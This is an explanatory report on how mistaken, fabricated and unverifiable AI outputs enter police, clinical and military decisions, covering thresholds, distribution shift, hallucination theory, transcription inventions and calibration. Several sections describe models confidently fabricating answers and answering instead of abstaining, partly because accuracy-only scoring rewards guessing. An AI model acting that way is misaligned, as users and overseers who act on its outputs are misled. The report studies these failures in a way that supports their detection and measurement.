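# Fabricated, Mistaken and Unverifiable AI Outputs in Life-or-Death Decisions

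## How a model's output reaches a life-or-death decision

Police forces, hospitals and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to arrest, how to treat a patient and what to attack. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, rather than writing the rules themselves. The adjusted program, called a model, turns an input such as a photograph or a sound recording into an output such as a name, a warning or a paragraph of text. Usually, that output leads to an arrest, treatment or attack only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that wrongly identifies a target can kill at once, without human input, whereas a false identification by a decision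 support system does harm only when somebody acts on it.

People have good reason to act on a model's outputs, which are often right and arrive quickly. But a wrong output usually looks just like a right one. Whether it does harm depends largely on what the person uses it for and whether anyone can notice the mistake.

### Pattern recognisers and generative models

A pattern-recognition system sorts inputs by giving each a numerical score. For a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the score rises with the image's resemblance to known cancers; for two photographs of faces, it rises with their similarity. The software reports a match or raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that the score need not be a probability, so a similarity of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90% chance that the photographs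 show the same person.

A generative model produces new text, speech transcripts or images. A text generator calculates how likely each word fragment is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Many transcription models do the same with a recording as an extra input, so they can transcribe garbled audio as words that would plausibly fit there. Image generators commonly start with random noise and change it step by step into a picture that fits a description. These procedures don't check the finished output against the world, which is why such models sometimes produce fabricated outputs, statements with no basis in the input, the sources or fact.

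Some police forces use software that drafts officers' reports from body-worn camera audio. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), rejected the claim that such a draft contains only what the camera recorded. The model receives the audio and an instruction such as "draft a police report", and infers a narrative from both.

Many products combine both kinds of model. A military intelligence platform may use a pattern recogniser to detect vehicles in satellite images and a generative model to answer an analyst's questions in plain English. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticism of "AI" in general is of little use because each component fails in its own way. For example, face recognition can pick out the wrong person, and software that scans intercepted calls can flag a harmless local expression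 as suspect.

### The threshold and the two errors

Suppose a program scores ten chest X-rays. The four from patients with a disease score 0.92, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.38, and the six from healthy patients score 0.71, 0.55, 0.42, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07. An alert for a healthy patient is a false alarm, or false positive, and no alert for a sick patient is a miss, or false negative.

| Threshold | Sick patients found | Misses | False alarms |
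|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold classifies all ten patients correctly, because one healthy patient scores higher than two of the sick ones. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A better model would separate the two groups' scores more clearly.

Where to set it depends on what each error costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, gives the standard rule. Let *p* be the probability that the thing sought is present, let a false alarm cost 1, and let a miss cost β. Acting on the case then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of β*p*. The two are equal at

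*p* = 1 / (1 + β),

so it pays to act above that value and not below it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. If the errors are equally bad it is 0.5. The kidney study reports its results for a miss half as costly as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at two thirds. The rule assumes that *p* is a real probability, and a raw score may not be one.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". The common default of 0.5 suits cases where the two classes are about equally frequent and the two kinds of error about equally serious. Neither condition holds in cancer screening or in the search for a suspect. An agency that keeps the default has still accepted the vendor's judgement about how many wrong suspects are as bad as one missed offender.

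### Ground truth and distribution shift

Counting a model's errors requires ground truth, the facts that show whether each output was right, and these may take years to arrive. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial system on images that the Norwegian screening programme had collected between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening. Another 1,812, known as interval cancers, were found within two years of a screening that had ended without a cancer diagnosis.

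When the system flagged the 3% of examinations with the highest scores, it caught 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 67.0% of all the cancers once those late cases were included. The software and the images were the same in both calculations. Norway could count the late cases because it has a national cancer registry. Police have no registry of offenders whom a face search missed, and after an air strike the evidence of who was in a building may no longer exist.

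Even a careful count of errors holds only for cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it is used on. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Shift can also happen over time. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators do not always notice the decline, because the software keeps returning scores in the usual format. Distribution shift is hard to deal with in war because an enemy hides its equipment and tries to deceive observers.

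### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right. In the example of the ten X-rays, the threshold of 0.75 has the highest accuracy, eight out of ten, but misses half of the sick patients. The thresholds of 0.50 and 0.35 both get seven out of ten right, although 0.50 misses one sick patient and 0.35 misses none.

The problem gets worse when the thing being looked for is rare. Fewer than 8 in 1,000 of the Norwegian examinations involved cancer. The table below shows accuracy calculated from Hovda and colleagues' counts, with false alarms rounded to the nearest hundred.

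| Examinations flagged | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,789 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Top 1% | 3,942 | 3,847 | 6,200 | 99.0% |
| Top 3% | 5,215 | 2,574 | 25,300 | 97.3% |
| Top 10% | 6,238 | 1,551 | 95,500 | 90.5% |

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary second look as equal errors. A program that called every woman healthy would have the highest accuracy, and accuracy drops at each step as the system finds more cancers.

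An average also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. If a system is wrong about half the cases in a group that makes up 2% of the total, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. In the Norwegian data, a randomly chosen examination with cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen one without cancer 92.7% of the time at the centres with Siemens scanners and 89.5% of the time on images from GE scanners. The two types of scanner were in different centres, so differences between the women may explain part of the gap, but a hospital with GE equipment would still learn little from the overall average of 92.1%.

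### Four uses of an output

The same output can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how people use it. They may use it as a lead to investigate, a recommendation for a decision, a filter that determines which cases a person sees at all, or a record on which others later rely.

| | Policing | Medicine | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead** | A face search gives a detective possible names | Software marks a spot on a scan for a radiologist to examine | Software marks a possible vehicle in a drone image |
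| **Recommendation** | A risk tool advises holding a suspect until trial | A program proposes a drug and a dose | A targeting tool proposes a building to strike |
| **Filter** | Officers read only the tips that software ranks highest | Software takes low-risk mammograms off the radiologist's list | Software passes on a few of thousands of intercepted calls |
| **Record** | A model drafts the report of an incident | A model drafts the note of a consultation | A model's summary of intercepts goes into a target file |

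Written policies often allow an output to be used only as a lead. Under the New York City Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition* (2026), the software returns a pool of candidates, trained staff compare the faces by eye, and any remaining match is an investigative lead that cannot by itself justify an arrest or a search warrant. The US Department of Justice recommends the same limit to police forces across the country. This limit protects people only if detectives investigate the lead. If a busy detective skips that work, the match in effect serves as an identification.

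A recommendation gives the person a finished answer that they only have to approve. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this can turn the person into a passive approver. Experiments can test how well human review catches errors. Military recommendations may also come well before an attack, since decision support systems are used when planners choose objectives and draw up target lists. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, adds that scores and probabilities can make an assessment seem objective even when its data has large gaps.

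The roles overlap in practice. A tool that ranks people as possible targets recommends those at the top of the list and filters out everyone below the point where the analyst stops reading.

### Why filters and records are the hardest to correct

A wrong lead or recommendation at least reaches a person who might doubt it, but nobody looks at a case that a filter has wrongly discarded.

Breast cancer screening shows both the appeal and the difficulty of filters. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. A "rule-out" program could spare them the images least likely to show cancer. Hovda and colleagues calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never read the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores.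 The share of all cancers found at screening would have fallen only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.3%, but that difference represents 107 women whose cancers radiologists did find. In 12 of those cases, both radiologists had independently rated the image as suspicious.

The researchers could count those 107 women only because radiologists had read every image. Once a hospital switches the filter on, nobody reads the discarded images, and the same cancers surface at the next screening or when symptoms appear. Statisticians use the term selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned for trial, which is what a bail risk tool is supposed to predict. Medical researchers have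 known the same problem since the 1980s as verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort estimates of how it will perform on everyone else.

Staff who review what a filter flags see every false alarm but hardly any misses. This gives them a reason to raise the threshold, and each rise adds misses that nobody counts. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses a rule with the opposite preference. It treats permanently discarding a crucial piece of evidence as the critical failure and keeping an irrelevant document as only a loss of usefulness, and the system keeps whatever it is unsure about. Even with such a rule, the only direct way to learn what a filter misses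 is to examine a sample of what it has discarded.

Often, the people who read a record were not present and are reading it after the witness has left or the patient has forgotten the exact words. A police report becomes the official account of an incident, and prosecutors and judges use it when deciding on charges and pretrial release. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California Senate press release.

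People also make mistakes in medical records, and doctors have long copied old errors from one note to the next. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, suggests that machine errors may be more uniform and less conspicuous than a clinician's, and so more likely to spread unnoticed. In a small experiment, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial products on simulated consultations that contained 20 mistakes by an interpreter. One product carried 11 of them into the clinical note and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in rendering the patient's speech, one product passed on eight and the other passed on all ten. A doctor who later reads a statement about the patient in such a note sees no sign that an interpreter garbled it.

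Keeping the source material makes it possible to check a doubtful record. According to the legal summary *SB 524*, a California law in force since January 1, 2026 requires official police reports to disclose that AI helped write them. The agency must also keep the first machine draft for as long as the final report, together with a trail that leads back to the footage. The same need exists in war. Geairon argues that any later judgement on whether an attack was lawful depends on tracing how people interpreted and weighed the information they had. If the target file contains a model's summary of an intercepted call and nobody kept the call itself, an investigator can establish what the commander read but not whether it was true.

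## Fabricated outputs and why models produce them

A model's summary of an intercepted phone call can be wrong because the caller lied, because the model mistook one word for another, or because the model added a sentence that matches nothing in the call. Only the added sentence is fabricated, meaning it has no basis in the input, the sources or fact. The input is what the user supplies, such as a recording. The sources are the texts and databases the model learned from or can look up.

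Most people call fabricated outputs hallucinations, but researchers define the term in different ways. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to any untrue answer that a model gives confidently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the material or instructions the user supplied. Both definitions are broader than fabrication, so a published hallucination rate may include other kinds of mistakes.

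### Three test cases

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for evidence on a drug and receives the authors, title and journal of a study that does not exist. The citation is fabricated even if every named author is a real researcher in the field. In a real example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, and none got either one right.

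Suppose a transcript of a consultation contains the sentence "I take insulin every morning", but nobody said it. The sentence is fabricated even if the patient does take insulin, because a transcript is a record of speech. If the doctor said "fifteen milligrams" and the transcript has "fifty", the model has misread its input, because the error comes from a sound on the recording. The two errors can be hard to tell apart when the audio is poor and the invented words loosely resemble the noise.

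In the third case, a military database lists a building as a depot, but the building has since become a clinic. A model that looks up the building and outputs "depot" has correctly reported outdated data. The output is false and may be deadly, but it is based on a source, and updating the database would fix it. If the database had no entry and nothing else pointed to a depot, the same output would be a fabrication. An analyst who sees only the word "depot" can't tell whether the model reported outdated data or fabricated the answer.

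Like a fabricated output, a deliberate falsehood may have no basis in fact, but it also involves someone choosing to mislead. A police officer who instructs a model to describe a weapon that he knows was not there is lying with the model's help. A model can fabricate without anyone intending to deceive, because a program that picks likely words can produce a false sentence in the same way as a true one. It can also produce a true sentence by luck. If a model picks a person's birthday at random and happens to be right, the output isn't fabricated and a test will count it as correct, but the same method would give the wrong date for nearly everyone else.

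### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors with a statistical argument, revised for *Nature* in May 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". The argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which engineers then refine in post-training to make it more useful and accurate.

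Some things are easier to learn from examples than others. OpenAI illustrates this with photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. But if the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program could learn to predict them from the pictures.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to writing by relating it to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all the plausible statements on a subject into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. They then define a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the language the model is learning, and half are errors drawn at random. A base model can be used to classify the items, since it assigns a probability to every statement. The procedure accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|*E*|, where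 |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise.

Let *m* be the share of test items that this procedure misjudges, and let *err* be the share of errors among the statements that the model itself produces. Then

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements that the procedure accepts and the total probability the true distribution of text gives to them.

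The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the procedure accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the procedure rejects valid statements, the model must give each of them a low probability, and together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output. But when δ is small, the statements that the model gives a low probability make up about the same share of its output as of real text. Few of these statements in the model's output can be valid, so the rest must be errors.

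Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. If the birthdays of 1,000 people did not appear in the training text, there are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones, ignoring leap years. A model with no information about these birthdays gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the procedure rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies every true statement and no false ones, which makes *m* one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1,000/364,000, or 99.73%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.73%.

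The argument would be weak if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining, which adjusts a model to give real text the highest possible probability. If the accepted statements had too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the fit, and further training should make such a simple improvement. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it requires agreement at only one threshold.

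### Facts that occur once

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a base model will face a fact it has never seen. The method comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The proportion of draws in a sample that produced something seen exactly once is roughly the probability that the next draw will be something new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most species only once is more likely to see an unfamiliar one tomorrow than a birdwatcher who keeps seeing the same ten.

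Suppose a small training text contains ten statements of birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about a second person, and one about each of two other people. Two of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The rate is a share of statements, not of people, half of whom appear once here.

If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. These errors come from facts that are missing from the training data, and the number of singletons, facts that appear there exactly once, indicates how many are missing. The result therefore holds even if the model recalls every singleton perfectly.

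The full result includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows and *N* is the number of training statements. For birthdays *w* is 364. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, a million training statements guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, and 100 million guarantee 18.0%. "At least 20%" is thus an approximation for very large collections of text.

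Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. One such model memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

### The assumptions and a test

The singleton result rests on the assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording and that users' questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that error rates would be higher if these assumptions failed. They also assume that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so knowing one doesn't help with another. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of drug doses, which a model may partly infer from related drugs, so the estimate is less reliable for doses.

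The theory also does not easily explain invented studies. Kalai and Vempala proved an early form of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but conceded that references to books and articles do not commonly appear just once in training text. They suggested that models might instead invent references because they have limited capacity and must store a vast number of facts.

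Some errors don't involve rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The input contained the answer, so this was a misreading. Language models process text in fragments, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text or fail on problems that no efficient program can solve, such as decrypting a message without the key.

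Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link with rare facts directly. They trained very simple language models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers set the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated. As it rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The direction of this change fits the theory, but the slope is only half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. However, the models also became less well calibrated as the rate rose, which weakens the bound.

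Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This concentrated probability on facts the models had learned well. It reduced fabrication by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. So the amount of fabrication depends partly on how engineers prepare the training data. However, the experiment used lists of film facts and short biographies, so it can't show how much the method would help in a hospital.

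### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a base model to decline whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute its failure to do so largely to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

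"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used graded marks, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing fabrications. If wrong answers lost points, a model that was unsure could score better by abstaining than by guessing.

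OpenAI illustrates the problem with the results of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was wrong on 26% of all questions and on 54% of the questions it answered. OpenAI counts abstentions separately and does not state in its post whether the models could search the web. The figures describe two models on one test and should not be used to estimate the error rate of a 2026 model in a clinic.

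A marking scheme can also inflate a fabrication rate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that an exact-match test will reject a correct answer whose wording is not on the answer list. A rejected answer does not by itself prove that the model invented anything.

The calculation about expected scores is correct. It is less certain that scoring explains why fabrication persists, because Kalai and colleagues support that claim with a survey of tests, not an experiment that retrains a model under different scoring. Users may also encourage fabrication. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to an admission that the model lacked the answer.

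### Abstention, retrieval and new statements

Kalai and colleagues disagree with several researchers who have argued that fabrication is inevitable, since the lower bound applies only to models with a small δ. They describe a program that never fabricates because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. A program that abstained on every question would also never fabricate, but it would be useless.

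Imamura uses mathematical logic to give a worst-case result that a program that always either answers or abstains, and is never wrong, must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. In a formal system rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements can be proved, some can be refuted, and some can be neither proved nor refuted. Suppose such a program answered "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one, with any output allowed for the rest. Its "yes" answers would then form a computable set that separates the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists.

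The limit does not apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every question. Imamura also notes that the theorem does not estimate how often real models fabricate. A doctor who wants to know what a patient said does not face an undecidable problem. For her, the drawback of abstention is practical, since someone has to listen to the recording again whenever the software marks a passage as inaudible.

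With retrieval, a model searches the web or a set of documents and uses what it finds, instead of relying on what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces fabrication, as a number of studies have found. But a search may return nothing useful, and a model scored on accuracy still does better by guessing when that happens. Retrieval also doesn't prevent a model from miscounting letters, and it will return outdated information if the source contains it, such as the old label on the clinic.

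Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that engineers cannot prevent fabrication just by giving up calibration, even if calibration forces models to err. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that do not occur in its training data. Their framework treats everything in the training data as true, so a model can fabricate only if it innovates. They prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly fabricate.

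Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and |*U*| the number of unseen ones. Each unseen statement then has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true. If that ratio is one in 1,000, a model that produces any new statements has at least a 99.9% chance of giving some probability to a falsehood. There is also at least a 95% chance that at least 98% of its new output is false.

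This result does not depend on calibration or the size of the training set. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound gave no information once the training set was large enough, which left open the hope that more data alone would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that continues to innovate.

The second assumption is also the weak point. A model that has learned the pattern of arithmetic can produce a correct sum that was not in its training data. The framework cannot account for this, since it defines a fact as whatever can occur in the source of the training text. Das and Srivastava tried a less artificial case by training simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. They found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and machine judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not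 whether its contents were true. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce fabrication even while the model keeps producing new statements.

Both this result and the 2023 bound concern a model that writes without a prompt. In policing, medicine and war, a model usually works from a recording, an image or a file. Each report it drafts is a new text, so a ban on new statements would rule out every report. Users need to know whether the material they supplied supports each sentence.

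### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition is a clear test of that, because anyone with the recording can check the transcript against it. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in 2023. Many transcripts were highly accurate, but about 1% contained whole phrases or sentences that had no basis in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence or a false claim of authority. Inventions were more common for people whose speech contained long silences. Such silences are a frequent symptom of aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language.

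When a speaker pauses, Whisper has little speech to transcribe, but it can still produce a likely continuation. This error may therefore most affect people who pause often and are least able to correct the transcript, such as patients after a stroke.

If each recorded segment had a 1% chance of containing a fabrication, independently of the others, a consultation of 100 segments would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Koenecke and colleagues deliberately included speakers with aphasia, so the rate they found may be too high for an ordinary clinic. Their rate is also for software that is now three years old.

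Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, barely rises when a transcript contains an invented sentence. It divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. An invented sentence of ten words in a 1,000-word consultation adds one percentage point, the same as confusing "a" and "the" ten times. A hospital that wants to measure fabrication has to count invented statements separately.

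It also has to separate them from errors in the input that the software passes on. The two commercial scribes that copied most of an interpreter's mistakes into clinical notes were reporting words that somebody had spoken. That experiment therefore measured how errors spread, and a product's result on it doesn't show whether the product invents details such as symptoms.

### Why a model answers when it should decline

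A model may answer a question it should decline even though its internal calculations contain signs that no answer is available. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten openly available language models from five families, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One collection contains questions with no definitive answer. The other two supply a text with each question, and for the unanswerable questions that text lacks the necessary information. In one of these two, a supporting document was removed, which is roughly what happens when a search fails to find the right page.

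Nguyen and colleagues looked at the scores each model gave to possible first word fragments of its response. They took the highest score among fragments that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

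In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the larger difference about 81% of the time, averaged across the models and collections. The models' calculations therefore contain information about whether an answer is available. Yet the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with model averages ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 41% for a Gemma model with four billion. These are rates of unsupported answering on questions chosen to test abstention, and the rate in ordinary use depends on how often users ask such questions.

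To find where the decision to answer or abstain arises, the researchers attached a dial to each of a model's internal components. They tuned the dials to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the others, first while pushing every dial open and then while pushing every dial shut. Components whose dials resisted the push mattered to the decision. They were a small part of each model (median 5.2%). Components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, while others in later layers favoured abstention but were often too weak to reverse that preference.

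Even when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the late components 1,000 times, the number of unsupported answers hardly changed. They had better results with a small additional program that used the activity of the relevant components to determine whether the model should answer. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the original difference in scores and made 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. The gains carried over to other question sets and to models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

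Nguyen and colleagues describe the fault as a failure of control rather than knowledge, in which the model's signal that a question is unanswerable does too little to stop it from answering. That signal is not evidence of an intention to mislead, so it does not make the unsupported answers lies. The finding is consistent with the complaint about accuracy scoring, because training that rewards guesses could produce this weakness, but the experiment did not test the cause. Their remedy requires access to a model's internal activity, which a hospital or police force that buys a finished product often does not have.

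## Confidence, calibration and withholding an answer

A hospital or police force usually can't look inside the models it buys, but many products give each output a confidence score, such as 95%. For the score to help people decide which outputs to rely on, outputs marked 95% should be right about 95% of the time, and wrong outputs should tend to get lower scores than right ones.

### What calibration measures

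A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its outputs that turn out right. Formally, for every level of confidence *c*,

P(the output is right, given a stated confidence of *c*) = *c*.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* traces the calibration requirement to the statistician Philip Dawid and explains it with weather forecasts. It should rain on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

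Suppose a system assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 outputs, and 880 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 7 percentage points. Someone who trusted the stated figure would expect 50 errors and get 120.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. Researchers sort the outputs into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |mean confidence in bin *b* − share right in bin *b*|,

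where *n_b* is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *n* is the total. If the same system also gave 1,000 outputs a confidence of 65% and 640 of those were right, the gap in that bin would be 1 point and the ECE would be 4 points. The average makes the system look better than it is at 95%, the level at which people are most likely to act.

Wide bins can completely hide miscalibration. Suppose 500 outputs have a confidence of 91% and are right 99% of the time, while another 500 have a confidence of 99% and are right 91% of the time. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. If each group had its own bin, the ECE would be 8 percentage points. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten equal bins and warn that the result depends on this choice.

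A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a system useful. About 0.77% of the Norwegian screening examinations involved cancer. A program that gave every examination a 0.77% chance of cancer would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help a radiologist decide which images to look at. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0% would have a calibration error of zero if it fabricated every answer, and the largest possible error if every answer was right.

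The Norwegian program fails because it doesn't rank cases. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUROC of its ratings was 0.714, so they predicted success better than guessing would, but they put a random success and a random failure in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

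### Classifier scores and token probabilities

Engineers can turn a classifier's score into a probability by running the software on cases with known answers and recording how often each range of scores is right. The probability holds only for similar cases. Suppose that in a specialist clinic, where half the patients have a disease, an alert with a particular score is right 90% of the time. The score has raised the odds of disease from 1:1 to 9:1. In a screening programme where 1 person in 100 has the disease, the same score raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or a probability of about 8%. The software will still display 90%, and this error can occur even if the scans of sick and healthy people look exactly as they did in the clinic. Similarity scores for faces have the same weakness.

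A language model's counterpart to a score is the probability it gives each word fragment, or token, as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers for their length, so researchers often use a kind of average instead. The probabilities also depend on wording as well as content. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them, so a model can seem unsure of a fact when it just has several ways to express it. A variant called P(True) avoids some of this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct and reading the probability of the reply "true".

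*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with confidence stated in words for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions about obscure facts. Token probabilities were closer to the true rate of success, with an expected calibration error of 0.44 against 0.53, but they were worse at ranking the answers. When the researchers used each signal to pick the 45% of questions that the model should answer, 61% of the answers were wrong with token probabilities and 57% with stated confidence. Neither signal was good enough to use. The researchers could not make this comparison for the commercial models in the study, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because they had no access to those models' token probabilities.

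### Confidence stated in words

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the reply is also generated text, and it may reflect how people usually write about confidence as much as the chance that the model's answer is wrong.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

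(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. The second term depends on the chance of being right, so the score does not measure calibration alone. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875.

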